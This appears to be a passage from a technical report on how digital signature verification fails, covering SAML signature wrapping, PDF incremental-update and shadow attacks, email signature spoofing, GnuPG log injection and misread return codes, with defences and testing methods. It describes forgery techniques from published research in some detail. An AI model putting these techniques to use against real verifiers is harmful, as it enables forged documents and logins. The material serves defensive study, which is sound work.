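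This is harder when the verifier and the calling program are separate products. A company may have a gateway that checks signatures at the edge of its network and forwards the messages to applications that other suppliers wrote. Somorovsky and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the parts together:

- The verifier deletes everything unsigned before it forwards the message. It keeps unsigned elements only as empty containers if a signed element lies inside them.
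- The verifier picks a random number r, attaches it to every signed element, and sends r along with the message. The application then accepts only elements that carry r.

For the second method, the researchers proved that a forger's chance of success is at most the larger of his chance of breaking the signature algorithm and his chance of guessing r, which is 2^−*l* if r has *l* bits. With 128 bits, a guess succeeds about three times in 10^39. The proof assumes that the verifier correctly identifies what was signed, so it would not have covered ruby-saml, which would have attached r to the forged assertion. SAML's rules don't allow extra attributes on an assertion, so the researchers suggested carrying r in a processing instruction instead.

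PortSwigger doubts that small repairs can work and concludes that SAML libraries need significant restructuring, even if this breaks existing programs. The history of ruby-saml supports this conclusion. Its maintainer had good reason to avoid an update that many users couldn't install, but the compromise left two parsers in the code, and the next attack used them.

The alternative is to stop using formats that put the signature inside the document it signs. GitHub's post describes how confusing XML signatures are and mentions the option of using a simpler standard to pass a signed username between systems. W3C acknowledges that the flexibility of XML signatures makes more attacks possible, and advises developers to simplify their use where they can.

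When the signature is stored outside the document, the verifier hashes the file exactly as it arrives. It doesn't have to search for the signed part or canonicalize anything, and adding an element or a comment changes the digest. The attacks on ruby-saml, Net::SAML2, Node-SAML and authentik all depended on changing a file after it was signed, so they would all have failed this check.

Leaving XML has drawbacks, though. Organisations can't drop SAML until the services they log in to support something else, and signed XML documents already in archives will need checking for years. XML signatures also let people add to a document without disturbing the part that someone else signed. American clerks, for example, add stamps and case numbers to signed warrants. A new format could handle these additions by leaving the judge's file untouched and putting them in a second signed file that includes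 the digest of the first.

Simpler formats can also have flaws. The signature on a JSON Web Token covers the exact bytes of the header and payload, so wrapping doesn't arise, but the format introduced the "none" algorithm and the confusion between kinds of key. Signing the exact bytes of a file also doesn't help if the signer can be led to sign something ambiguous, as certificate authorities were when they certified names with null characters. PDF files keep the signature inside the document, as XML does, and have similar problems.

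For a new system such as the court-order exchange, a format other than signed XML is the better choice. The agency and the judiciary control both ends and have no old software to support, so they are free to use one. Wrapping has recurred for more than twenty years, even in libraries whose developers could easily have known about it, which suggests that the format makes the mistake too easy. Where SAML is already in use, repair is the only realistic option for now. Repairs that changed what the program reads have a better record than those that blocked one kind of input.

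### Acting only on the bytes the verifier returns

Under both responses, the calling program should act only on the bytes the verifier returns. W3C gives similar advice in the standard's security section, under the headings "Only What is Signed is Secure" and "'See' What is Signed".

To follow the rule, the verifier has to return the canonicalized bytes that it hashed, not just "true" or "false". The calling program then reads the order from those bytes and discards the original file. In the wrapping example, the verifier would return the order to release file 4471 to Ms Lee. The order for Mr Black would never reach the AI system, because no signature covers it.

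The rule also works against most of the later variants. Net::SAML2 would have received only the signed assertion. Node-SAML would have read "fakeadmin", the text that xml-crypto hashed, and authentik would have read the full username with the comment removed. When canonicalization failed in ruby-saml, the verifier would have returned an empty string, which contains no username.

This rule would not have stopped the first ruby-saml attack of 2025. The library computed the forged assertion's digest and found a match, so it would have returned the forgery as verified. The verifier therefore has to follow the same rule internally. It should first check the signature over the signed block, then take the reference and the digest from those verified bytes, and only then look for the order. GitHub likewise calls for a direct connection between the content, its digest and the signature.

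The rule also doesn't detect a missing piece. If the court signs a restriction separately and a forger removes it, every byte the verifier returns is still genuine. The calling program needs a list of what a complete order must contain, or the court must sign the order as a single element.

A forger can also send a genuine order a second time. *Chai* (2026) reports that a widely deployed identity service accepted the same signed SAML response repeatedly. SAML libraries differ in whether they prevent this themselves or leave it to the calling program, and many only pass on the assertion's id. The agency's tool should record the id of each order it carries out and refuse any order whose id it has already recorded. It must read the id from the verified bytes, or a forger could change it.

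## Signed PDFs and emails that show something other than what was signed

The court in the example might sign its orders as PDFs, which some American judges already use for warrants, or send them in signed emails. Like XML, both formats can keep the signature in the same file as the content, and both are mainly meant for people to read on a screen.

In the cases so far, the verifier accepted something it should have rejected. With PDFs and emails, a check can also fail when the verifier is right, because the on-screen display misleads the reader about what the signer signed. A program that doesn't use the display avoids some of these deceptions but not all.

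### What a PDF signature covers

A PDF file consists mostly of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images. An index after the objects lists their positions, and a trailer at the end of the file gives the position of the index. A viewer reads the trailer first, then the index, then the objects.

A program can change a PDF by leaving the existing bytes alone and appending new objects, a new index and a new trailer. This is called an incremental update. If a new object has the same number as an old one, the viewer shows the new one. Incremental updates let several people sign the same contract in turn. Each signature is added as an update, and the earlier signatures still verify because the bytes they cover haven't changed.

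A PDF signature identifies those bytes by position, in a field called the byte range. The field holds the start and length of two stretches of the file. Suppose the court's order is 10,000 bytes long and has this byte range:

0 6000 8000 2000

The digest covers 6,000 bytes from the start of the file and 2,000 bytes from position 8,000. The gap between them holds the signature value and the certificates, which the digest has to leave out, as in XML.

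If someone appends a 500-byte update, the file grows to 10,500 bytes and the signature still verifies. The new bytes might contain a second judge's signature, or a new page that releases file 9032 to Mr Black. The signature check gives the same result in both cases, so the viewer has to examine the addition and decide whether it is harmless. The PDF standard gave developers no procedure for doing this.

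### Twenty-one of 22 viewers

In *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019) tested 22 desktop PDF viewers at Ruhr University Bochum. They assumed that the forger had a PDF signed by someone the victim trusted, such as an Amazon invoice, but not the signer's private key. They altered a signed test file in various ways and opened the altered files in each viewer. They counted an attack as fully successful if the viewer displayed the altered content and reported the signature exactly as it did for the original, including in the detailed signature panel.

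At least one attack worked on 21 of the 22. The exception was Adobe Reader 9 for Linux, which Adobe had last updated in 2013. The viewers lacked three kinds of check:

- **Missing information.** Four viewers could report a valid signature when the file lacked data needed to check it. In Adobe's current reader, it was enough to remove the byte range. The program then had no way of knowing which bytes to hash, but it told the user that all signatures were valid. Adobe's reader resisted every other attack in the study.
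- **Unnoticed additions.** Eleven viewers failed to report some updates. Most could spot an ordinary update, often by looking for a new index or trailer. If these were missing or malformed, the signature check noticed nothing, while the code that draws the pages repaired the file and displayed the new content.
- **Extra content in the gap.** Seventeen viewers did not make sure that the gap held only a signature. A forger could enlarge it, put his own pages there and move some of the signed bytes elsewhere in the file, where the verifier still found and hashed them. This is signature wrapping adapted to PDF, and a single altered file fooled 14 viewers.

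Mladenov and colleagues proposed a strict procedure that prevents all of these attacks. The first stretch must begin at byte 0, neither stretch may be empty, and the gap may contain only the characters of the encoded signature. The second stretch must end exactly where the file ends. In the example, 8,000 + 2,000 equals the file length of 10,000, so the order passes. After the 500-byte update, the sum no longer matches the file length, so the order fails.

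However, the procedure would also reject the earlier signatures on any contract that several people had signed, since only the last signature covers the whole file. Mladenov and colleagues suggested telling the user that the earlier signatures are valid for an earlier version of the file.

The researchers reported the flaws through Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, and published them in February 2019. According to their blog post *Shadow Attacks* (Web-in-Security, 2020), most vendors fixed their viewers promptly. To handle content added after signing, the vendors listed which objects were dangerous and which were harmless. This kept multiple signatures working but depended on the lists being right.

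### Additions that looked harmless

*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) tested the repaired viewers against a forger who helps write the document before someone else signs it. This is realistic, because employees often draft contracts that their managers sign. In the court-order example, the forger could be a lawyer who drafts an order for the judge.

The lawyer hides something in the draft. The judge sees a harmless order and signs it. The lawyer then appends a small, correctly formed update that brings the hidden content into view. Mainka and colleagues found several kinds of update that viewers treated as harmless even though they changed what the reader saw:

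- A picture covers part of the text, and the update makes the picture disappear.
- The update replaces a font so that the same characters look different on the page. In one test, this changed the digits of a bank account number.
- A form field has a stored value and a separate appearance. The signer sees the name of a charity, and the update changes the appearance to the forger's name, which was the stored value all along.
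- The file contains an unused second version of a page, and a new index directs the viewer to that version.

Mainka and colleagues tested 29 applications, counting the Windows, macOS and Linux versions of a product separately. Sixteen were vulnerable to at least one attack. Another ten showed the same warning after an attack as after a legitimate change, such as a second signature, so users couldn't tell the two apart. The other three were macOS applications that reported the signature as invalid after any update.

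The vendors responded more slowly this time. When Mainka and colleagues retested in December 2020, seven months after reporting the flaws, 11 of the 26 affected applications were still vulnerable, and five of those had received no update of any kind.

The repairs also differed in quality. Adobe began comparing the document with and without the update, which is better than using a list of update types because the result depends on what the addition changes. LibreOffice began telling users that a signature covered only part of the document whenever an update came after that signature. This is safe, but users who see the message on every contract with two signatures may learn to ignore it.

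Mainka and colleagues conclude that a viewer has to choose between following the PDF standard and being secure. Adobe's fix suggests the choice is less stark, although the retest could show only that known attacks no longer worked.

### Certified PDFs

The PDF standard also lets the signer decide which harmless additions to allow. The signer does this by certifying the document, which means signing it with one of three permission levels. Level 1 allows no changes, level 2 allows people to fill in forms and add signatures, and level 3 also allows comments and other annotations. The US Government Publishing Office uses certified PDFs for official publications.

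Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Specification*, showed that the permitted changes were dangerous. At level 3, three of the 28 annotation types they examined could add text or pictures that looked just like the original page, and another 11 could cover existing content. A forger could place a comment reading "Mr Black" over "Ms Lee", and the order would appear to name Mr Black.

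Level 2 forbids comments but allows new signatures. A signature in a PDF can have a visible part, and the standard let the new signer choose its wording, size and position. A forger could therefore use it to cover text, just as they could with a comment. The forger didn't need a trusted certificate for this signature.

The study tested 45 files in each of 26 applications, a total of 1,170 combinations. In 15 applications, a forged comment that complied fully with the standard produced no warning when the file opened. A forged signature did the same in eight. When the researchers also exploited programming errors, these counts rose to 18 for comments and 15 for signatures. The study counted 24 of the 26 applications as vulnerable to some degree, including those that displayed only a general notice.

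In both studies, the only applications that resisted every attack were macOS programs that also rejected legitimate changes. The two in this study declared a certification invalid after any comment, permitted or not.

Two different failures contributed to these results. A comment at level 3 is a permitted change, so a verifier that reports a valid certification is correct. The fault is in the display, which doesn't distinguish the signer's text from someone else's comment. A separate panel usually lists the comments, but no application opened it automatically, and in 15 applications an error in handling unlabelled comments kept forged ones off the list. The verifier itself was at fault in 11 of the 26 applications, which did not enforce the permission levels properly, for example by allowing comments at level 2.

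Rohlmann and colleagues found a more dangerous flaw in Adobe's programs. A certified document could run scripts with special privileges if the user fully trusted the signer's certificate, but the programs also ran scripts that a stranger had added inside a permitted comment or signature. Adobe fixed this in November 2020, outside its regular update schedule.

Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released patches for the display attacks in late 2020 or early 2021. Rohlmann and colleagues also proposed changes to the PDF standard, including a ban on the three most dangerous types of annotation in certified documents. Signers would also have to set aside places for later signatures before certifying.

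### Validation services

An agency that handles orders automatically would probably use a validation service or library instead of a desktop viewer. Such a service takes a file and returns a report without displaying the pages.

Mladenov and colleagues tried their 2019 attacks on eight online validation services and fooled six, including the one run by the signing company DocuSign. They could not evaluate a seventh because it rejected even genuine documents. The eighth gave correct results throughout.

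That service ran version 5.3.1 of the Digital Signature Service (DSS), the EU's open-source software for checking signatures. Another site ran version 5.2, which wrongly reported that the signature covered the full PDF after the researchers added a malformed update to a signed file. Rohlmann and colleagues' references list version 5.3.1 at the European Commission and version 5.2 at Italy's digital agency, so one public body was still running the older release when a better one was available.

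The DSS report gives the result in one field and the signature's scope in another. If DSS detects an addition made after signing, the scope field should show that the signature covers only part of the document. A program that checks only for "TOTAL PASSED" in the result field could therefore act on an altered order even when DSS had detected the addition.

The two later studies did not test services or libraries, because their attacks depended on what appeared on the page. Mainka and colleagues report that two online services added protection against shadow attacks anyway. All these results come from software released in 2020 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to which current products are safe. Mladenov and colleagues published their test files, and some vendors have added them to their own tests. An agency could run these files through its current verifier.

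### Signed emails

Two standards for signed email are in common use. S/MIME relies on certificates from certification authorities, while OpenPGP leaves users to decide whose keys they trust. In *Johnny, you are fired!*, Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019) tested 25 email programs, of which 20 supported OpenPGP and 22 supported S/MIME.

*Spoofing OpenPGP and S/MIME Signatures in Emails (multiple clients)* (Brinkmann, 2019), announced on 30 April 2019, describes attacks that make a forged email look as if a trusted contact had signed it. The attacks worked on 14 of the 20 OpenPGP programs tested and 15 of the 22 S/MIME programs. The affected programs included Thunderbird, Outlook and Apple Mail. In ten of the affected OpenPGP programs and seven of the affected S/MIME programs, users could not detect the forgery even by checking all the signature details the program displayed.

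Some email programs checked one text and displayed another. An S/MIME message can carry its text inside the signature or next to it. When a forged message had the genuine text inside the signature and a forged text next to it, Thunderbird, Apple's iOS Mail and two other programs verified the genuine text and displayed the forged one.

An email can also have several parts, only one of which is signed. Some programs marked the whole message as signed if any part was, so a forger could hide a genuine signed text in an email and display his own message instead. Müller and colleagues did this with a note that Phil Zimmermann, the inventor of PGP, had signed and published in 2001. Apple Mail then showed "Johnny, You are fired!" as a message signed by Zimmermann.

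All but one of the S/MIME programs avoided this attack because they required a signature over the whole message. OpenPGP programs were more lenient because mailing lists and forwarding often produce partly signed messages. Müller and colleagues still recommend the strict rule. It causes few problems for court orders, because the court can send them directly.

Other programs did not check that the signer was the sender. The mail program in Windows 10 marked a message as signed without comparing the signer with the address in the "From" line. Anyone with a certificate in their own name could sign an order and make it appear to come from the clerk of the court.

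The simplest attack needed no signature, so the verifier had nothing to check and made no mistake. Webmail programs such as Roundcube displayed the "verified signature" notice in the same area as the message, so a forger could draw an identical notice in the message itself. Five OpenPGP programs and four S/MIME programs had this weakness.

### Forged results from GnuPG

Fifteen of the 20 OpenPGP programs used GnuPG to check signatures. GnuPG is a separate program that reports its results as lines of text. It can also write a log, and some mail programs received the log and the results through the same channel.

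An OpenPGP message can include a filename chosen by the sender. GnuPG copied this name into its log without escaping line breaks, so a forger could add lines to the filename that imitated the report of a good signature, even if the message wasn't signed. Two widely used plugins, Enigmail and GPG Suite, and the mail program Mailpile treated these lines as real results.

The attack worked only if the user had turned on detailed logging, which is off by default. But experts often use it, and several guides recommended it. The flaw, CVE-2018-12020, affected all versions of GnuPG before 2.2.8.

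This attack works even if no one looks at a screen. Müller and colleagues found similar weaknesses outside email. The Python library python-gnupg also mixed the log with the results, which potentially exposed 717 applications that used it. A script for checking the signatures on Bitcoin's source code searched GnuPG's output too loosely. A forger could put a fake result in the name of his own key, and if he got that key into the user's collection, the script would accept changes he had signed.

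### What a program gets from the same file

A fake notice drawn in an email can't fool a program that gets its result directly from the verifier, but the other email attacks still work if the program reads the displayed part of the message or trusts the "From" line. The tests of online services showed that the 2019 PDF attacks also work against programs.

The shadow attacks and the attacks on certified PDFs are harder to judge, because the researchers looked at what appeared on the page. A program usually extracts the text from the file instead. How the files are built suggests what it would find:

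| Technique | What a person sees after the change | What a program is likely to extract |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced font | Forged account number | Original number |
| Comment placed over text | Forged text | Original text, perhaps with the comment |
| Picture removed from over text | Text that the signer never saw | The same text, even before the change |
| Form field with a false appearance | Forger's name | Forger's name, even before the change |
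| Index that leads to another page | Forged page | Forged page |

Extracting the text protects the program in the first two cases, but working from an image of the page, as some AI models do, does not. In the third and fourth cases, the program may act on the forger's content even if no one changes the file later. Even the strict byte-range procedure would not help, because the judge did sign those bytes, misled by what the screen showed.

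The protection has to come before signing. Mainka and colleagues wrote a tool, PDF-Detector, that looks for hidden content in unsigned files, for instance by checking whether a picture overlaps a block of text. They tested it on 26 files made with their own attack software and also used these files to tune it, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would miss new attacks or raise false alarms. A simpler option for a court is to produce its own PDF from the plain text of the lawyer's draft.

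To exclude changes made after signing, the agency's tool can cut the file off at the end of the signed byte range and read only what is left. This removes every comment, font and index added later. The tool should make the cut itself, because a viewer's command for opening the signed version isn't always reliable. When given that command on some of the 2019 test files, four viewers opened a version that still had the forged text and described it as unmodified.

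Cutting the file also removes genuine additions, such as an amendment in which the court narrows the release. A dishonest recipient can cut off the amendment before submitting the order, or submit a copy saved before the amendment, and the signature will still be valid. Nothing in either file indicates that a later version exists, so the agency would have to ask the court whether the order is still current.

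## How the calling program reads the result

In step 5 of the court-order example, the verifier returns its result and the AI system's tool decides whether to release the file. The result reaches the tool through several layers of code. The function that does the arithmetic passes its result to the function that checks the chain, which passes its own to the library's public interface, which passes one to the tool. If any layer misinterprets the result from the layer below, "invalid" can become "valid" even though the check itself was correct.

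### A duplicated line in Apple's code

On 21 February 2014, Apple released a security update for the iPhone without explaining what it repaired. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) set out the cause the next day. The flaw, CVE-2014-1266, was in Apple's code for encrypted connections to websites. In many such connections, the server sends a temporary key and signs it with the private key that matches its certificate. Apple's function for checking this signature worked roughly like this:

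```
result = add the random numbers to the hash
if result is an error: go to END
result = add the temporary key to the hash
if result is an error: go to END
go to END                              <- the duplicated line
result = finish the hash
if result is an error: go to END
result = check the signature
END: return result
```

Each step sets the result to 0 if it succeeds and to an error number if it fails. A normal "go to END" runs only after an error. The duplicated line had no condition, so the function always jumped to the end there and never reached the signature check. The step before the jump had succeeded, so the result was still 0, and the calling program treated the signature as correct.

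An attacker who could intercept traffic only had to copy the real site's certificates, which are public, and send his own temporary key with a false signature or none. Stricter certificate checks would not have helped, because the certificates were genuine. Most programs on iPhones and Macs relied on this code, but Chrome and Firefox did not.

Adam Langley, who wrote the post, also compiled a short program containing the same mistake with GCC and Clang, two common compilers. He turned on the option for "all warnings", but neither compiler reported that part of the code could never run. Clang had a warning for unreachable code, but the option didn't include it.

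The function was fragile because its result variable held "success" before the signature check had run. If the variable had started at "not verified" and changed only after that check, the same stray line would have made the function reject every genuine signature, and Apple would almost certainly have noticed before release.

### Error codes read as success

Ten days after Apple's update, the developers of the GnuTLS library fixed CVE-2014-0092, a flaw with much the same effect. Hoger (2014), in *GnuTLS GNUTLS-SA-2014-2*, warned that the library could accept a certificate that no trusted authority had issued. According to Red Hat, the software company where the flaw was discovered, an attacker could create such a certificate for any site.

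GnuTLS has an internal function that checks whether a certificate's issuer is a certification authority. It should return 1 for yes and 0 for no, but the steps inside it report errors as negative numbers. When a step failed, the function returned that negative number, and the calling code treated anything other than 0 as a yes. A certificate that caused an error during the check could therefore pass.

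The GnuTLS repair, which Mavrogiannopoulos (2014) titled *corrected return codes*, made errors count as failed verification. Apple's code used the instruction "goto fail" to jump to the end. Bicknell (2014) joked on a mailing list for network operators that Apple had fixed its flaw by removing a "goto fail" and GnuTLS had fixed its own by adding one.

OpenSSL's developers had confused errors with success five years earlier. Their function EVP_VerifyFinal has three possible results, as OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) explains: 1 if the signature is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and -1 if an error prevents the check. Some of the code that called this function tested only for 0:

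| Signature | Value returned | Caller that rejects only 0 | Caller that accepts only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Wrong | 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Malformed | -1 | Accepts | Rejects |

A forger was therefore more likely to succeed with a malformed signature than with a well-formed but invalid one. Ordinary use didn't reveal the flaw, CVE-2008-5077, because genuine servers don't send malformed signatures.

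The flaw affected programs that used OpenSSL to connect to servers with DSA or ECDSA keys (DSA is an older relative of ECDSA). Servers with RSA keys were safe. Operators could not fix the flaw on their servers because the mistake was in the software connecting to them. OpenSSL advised operators of affected servers to make sure that all connecting software had been upgraded or to stop using DSA and ECDSA certificates. Even after an operator stopped using a certificate, an impostor could misuse it until it expired, unless the certificate authority revoked it and the connecting software checked for revocation.

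The documentation described all three results, yet OpenSSL's own developers had misread them. Their patch corrected 13 comparisons in ten files, including one in a command-line tool that printed "Signature OK" for any result other than 0.

oCERT, a group that coordinated security repairs in open-source software, listed nine more products with the same mistake. They included NTP, which sets computers' clocks; the middleware for Belgium's electronic identity card; and Lasso, a library for SAML logins. oCERT had no repaired version to recommend for five of the nine. The consequences varied. ISC's *CVE-2009-0025* (2009) rated the flaw in BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, as low in severity.

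### Sound libraries and wrong settings

In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues studied how programs other than web browsers check the certificates of the servers they connect to. They redirected each program to a server of their own, which offered three certificates in turn:

- one that the researchers had signed themselves, with the right site name;
- one that they had signed themselves, with the wrong name;
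- a genuine certificate from a trusted authority, issued for a different site that the researchers owned.

A correctly written program rejects all three. When a program accepted one, the researchers examined its code to find out why. The programs that failed included Chase bank's Android app, an Amazon library for managing rented servers, and software from Amazon and PayPal that online shops used to send customers' payment details.

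The underlying libraries were mostly correct, and the mistakes were in the code that called them. For example, the widely used download library cURL had two settings for checking certificates. The setting for checking the chain was either true or false, but the setting for checking the site's name was a number. The default, 2, made cURL compare the name in the certificate with the site's name, while 1 only made it check that the certificate contained some name.

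Amazon's programmers set both to "true" to turn the name check on, but cURL read "true" as 1, which turned it off. PayPal's programmers made the same mistake in April 2012, while repairing an earlier version that had checked nothing.

Georgiev and colleagues called cURL's interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), cURL's maintainer, replied on the project's mailing list that, as far as he could tell, they based the criticism on this one setting with three values. He was right that the complaint was narrow, but that setting was enough to expose payment details.

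Lynx, a text-only browser, misread GnuTLS's results in a different way. The GnuTLS function it called returned a negative number for some errors. For others, such as an unknown issuer, it returned 0 and recorded the problem in a separate status variable. Lynx checked the status only when the number was negative, so neither of its two tests for an unknown issuer ran when the issuer was unknown.

OpenSSL also reported its result in two parts. Its function for opening a connection could report success while storing a certificate error elsewhere, and the calling program had to make a second call to retrieve the error.

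Georgiev and colleagues blame the design of the interfaces more than the programmers. The mistakes OpenSSL's developers made with their own function support this view. The study doesn't show how common such mistakes were, because it describes the programs that failed but doesn't give the share that passed. Its findings date from 2012, so they don't show how these products behave today.

### A caught exception in Cleo Harmony

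Some libraries signal failure by raising an exception, which interrupts the program, instead of returning a number. This is safer because a failure stops the program even if the programmer forgot to check the result. But a program can also catch the exception and carry on.

PentesterLab (2026) describes a flaw in Cleo Harmony, software that companies use to exchange files. The program checked the structure of each SAML login message but ignored the exceptions that a failed check raised. It then took the user's identity from the first assertion in the message, even if the signature covered a different one. This allowed signature wrapping, an attack that could let someone log in under any name.

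VulDB's *CVE-2026-84114* (2026), which appears to cover this flaw, lists versions up to 5.8.1.10 as affected and 5.8.1.11 as repaired. Its severity rating of 5.3 out of 10 seems too low, because researchers at the security company Armadin gained full administrator access by combining this flaw with a second one in how the program matched names to accounts. Administrators could run commands on the server through a built-in feature.

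Programmers often have a reason to catch exceptions. For example, a file-exchange server shouldn't crash because one customer sends a malformed message. The safe response is to catch the exception, reject that message and continue with the next one.

### Three results reduced to two

ETSI's draft standard uses words for its results and defines when a verifier should return each:

| Result | When the verifier returns it |
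|---|---|
| TOTAL-PASSED | The cryptographic checks succeed, and the signature meets every rule in the validation policy. |
| TOTAL-FAILED | The cryptographic checks fail, the signer's certificate was provably invalid at the time of signing, or the signature is too malformed to process. |
| INDETERMINATE | The checks do not establish either of the other results. |

Under these definitions, a malformed signature of the kind that produced -1 in OpenSSL is simply a failure.

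A stolen key can make the result for a genuine order INDETERMINATE. Suppose the clerk's office signs an order on 3 March. A thief copies the office's private key on 9 March, the judicial authority revokes the certificate on 10 March, and the order reaches the agency on 12 March. The verifier can't rely on the date in the order, because the thief could also sign an order and date it 3 March.

A time stamp, which is a signed statement from a separate service that a signature already existed at a certain time, can settle the question. Under ETSI's procedure, the verifier first tries to validate the order without one, which works only if the certificate has neither expired nor been revoked. If this gives no definite answer, the verifier looks for a time stamp. One from 3 March proves that the signature existed before the theft, and the order can pass. Without a time stamp, the result stays INDETERMINATE.

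Suppose the agency's tool reduces the result to yes or no. If INDETERMINATE becomes yes, the tool accepts the thief's backdated order. If it becomes no, the tool rejects that order but also treats the genuine one as a forgery. Staff then have no hint that the court could resolve the matter by confirming the genuine order or signing it again with a new key. ETSI's verifier also returns a report with the outcome of each check, which would show staff what was missing, but the tool leaves it out.

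How a program reduces the result to accept or reject also matters. ETSI writes its results with a hyphen, but the Portuguese government's validation service, on its page *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)*, writes TOTAL_PASSED with an underscore. If a programmer working from the ETSI standard makes the tool accept every result except "TOTAL-FAILED", it will accept INDETERMINATE and an empty reply. It will also accept every failure if the service spells those with an underscore too.

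A tool that accepts only "TOTAL-PASSED" would reject every order from the same service. Staff would notice on the first day, and nobody would get a file they shouldn't have. The comparison must also use the overall result, because individual checks in ETSI's procedure return PASSED. A tool that searches the whole report for that word may find it even when the signature has failed.

### Valid, but signed by whom?

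The Portuguese page shows the result and the signer's name in separate fields. Its entry for the EU's master list of trusted authorities gives the result as TOTAL_PASSED and, further down, the holder of the signing certificate as the European Commission. A program that reads only the result field can confirm that someone with an accepted certificate signed the list, but can't identify the signer.

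The lawyer who used his own certificate to issue a false one for the clerk's office could more simply write an order to release file 9032 to Mr Black and sign it with his own key, forging nothing. The digest matches, the chain leads to the judiciary's root, and even a perfect verifier returns TOTAL-PASSED. If the agency's tool checks only this result, it releases the file even though the lawyer has no power to order this. The flaw is in the calling program, so updating the verifier would not fix it.

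The third certificate in the 2012 study was genuine but belonged to someone else, so it tested for the same mistake. Apache HttpClient 3.1, a Java library for connecting to websites, accepted any certificate with a valid chain, whatever name it contained. Its developers added a name check in version 4, but other products continued to include the old version for years.

At the time, OpenSSL left the name check to the calling program. Georgiev and colleagues explain that different kinds of connection have different rules for matching names. Libraries that check signed documents have even less information to work with. They have no way to determine which offices may order the release of a personnel file, so the agency has to supply that rule.

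The tool should take the signer's name from the certificate that the verifier checked, not from the letterhead or signature line, because the lawyer can write "Clerk of the Court" in both. The tool should then look the signer up in a list of offices that may issue this type of order. A traffic court's clerk, for example, may be entitled to order the release of driving records but not of personnel files.

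A name alone can also identify the wrong person, as it did in the second Cleo Harmony flaw. The program kept ordinary users and administrators in separate databases. According to Expert Insights' *Cleo Harmony Token Flaw Let Any User Become Administrator*, the program took the name from an ordinary user's login token and looked it up in the administrators' database, without asking for a password. Most names weren't there, so the flaw went unnoticed in normal use. But an attacker who logged in as an ordinary user under an administrator's name received that administrator's powers.

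The agency could make a similar mistake if its list contained only personal names and a lawyer had the same name as a judge. Each entry should therefore include the authority that issued the certificate and an identifier that this authority gives to only one holder.

The judiciary could also issue an attribute certificate to each clerk's office that may sign release orders. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2024), the current edition of the standard, defines an attribute certificate as a signed statement that ties attributes, such as a role, to their holder. The agency would not have to update its list whenever an office opened or closed, but its verifier would have to check another signature and certificate chain, and track revocation for another kind of certificate. For an agency that deals with a few courts, a short list is simpler and leaves less code to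 go wrong, as long as someone at the agency removes offices that lose the power to issue orders.

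## How verification libraries are tested, proved correct and repaired

Most of the flaws described so far got past the developers' tests. Programmers tend to test a new verifier on genuine signatures and a few altered ones, which seldom reveal a missing check. To expose such a flaw, a tester needs inputs that nobody would send by accident and a way to determine the correct result for each.

### Tests with known answers

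The simplest method is to run the verifier on difficult inputs whose correct results experts have already worked out. Wycheproof, which Google published in 2016, is a collection of such tests for cryptographic functions. Each signature test gives a key, a message, a signature and the expected result, and many of the tests check for mistakes found in other libraries. The ECDSA tests include signatures in which r or s is zero, so running them on Java 15 before its release should have exposed the missing range check.

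Such tests take little effort to run, but they cover only the functions a developer points them at. wolfSSL's ECCSI code lacked the range check that its ordinary ECDSA code had, and ECDSA tests would not reveal this because they never call the ECCSI code. The tests would probably have missed wolfSSL's empty-digest flaw too, because a test that supplies a message and lets the library hash it never produces an empty digest.

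*We build X.509 chains so you don't have to* (Trail of Bits, 2024) introduced x509-limbo, a similar collection for certificate chains. Its makers found differences between Go's standard library, OpenSSL and two validators written in Rust. The two sets of rules that matter for websites are RFC 5280, the X.509 standard by Cooper and colleagues, and the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body.

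The right answer is harder to determine for certificates than for signature arithmetic, because the rules are sometimes unclear. *ARMOR* (Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. RFC 5280 requires a certificate's serial number to be positive, then requires authorities to make it non-negative. A certificate numbered 0 satisfies only the second rule.

### Comparing libraries with one another

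In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several libraries and examines the cases where they disagree, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues applied this to certificates in 2014, in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. They took real certificates apart and recombined the pieces at random, producing combinations of fields that no authority would issue. These combinations test code in a verifier that ordinary certificates never reach.

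When one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, a person has to find out why, and the reason is not always a flaw. *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* (Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025) compares how Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL match the issuer's name in a certificate with the name in the certificate above it in the chain. Chrome's developers deliberately chose to ignore capitalization and extra spaces, while Firefox's deliberately chose to compare the names exactly. If one certificate has "North Court" and the other has "north  court", Chrome treats the names as equal and Firefox doesn't.

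The method also misses any mistake that all the libraries share, as Debnath and colleagues point out. All seven libraries that Barenghi and colleagues tested accepted many of the same malformed certificates, and comparing the libraries would not have revealed these errors.

Small-scale differential testing is a good way to confirm a suspected flaw. Anthropic's researcher confirmed one in Botan by giving the same forged certificate to OpenSSL, which rejected it.

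### Working out which inputs a verifier accepts

In symbolic execution, a tool follows a program's code with variables in place of actual bytes. For a program that checks an RSA block, the tool represents the block's bytes as b1, b2, b3 and so on. When the program tests whether the first byte is 00, the tool follows both outcomes and records the condition for each. For every path that leads to "valid", the tool ends up with a list of conditions that the block must meet.

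If the verifier is correct, these conditions fix every byte for a given digest and layout. If the conditions allow more than one value for b9, a forger can choose its value, and the tester has found a gap like the one in python-rsa's padding check. The tester doesn't need to guess in advance that b9 is the byte to alter.

Chau and colleagues used symbolic execution on certificate code and found mistakes in how some libraries, such as MatrixSSL and axTLS, read dates. Debnath and colleagues explain that one date format in certificates gives the year as two digits, where 00 to 49 mean 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 mean 1950 to 1999. A library that put the boundary between these ranges in the wrong place could take a certificate that expired in 1999 for one valid until 2099. In 2019, Chau and others applied the same method to RSA signature checks and found that new variants of Bleichenbacher's forgery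 worked against several libraries.

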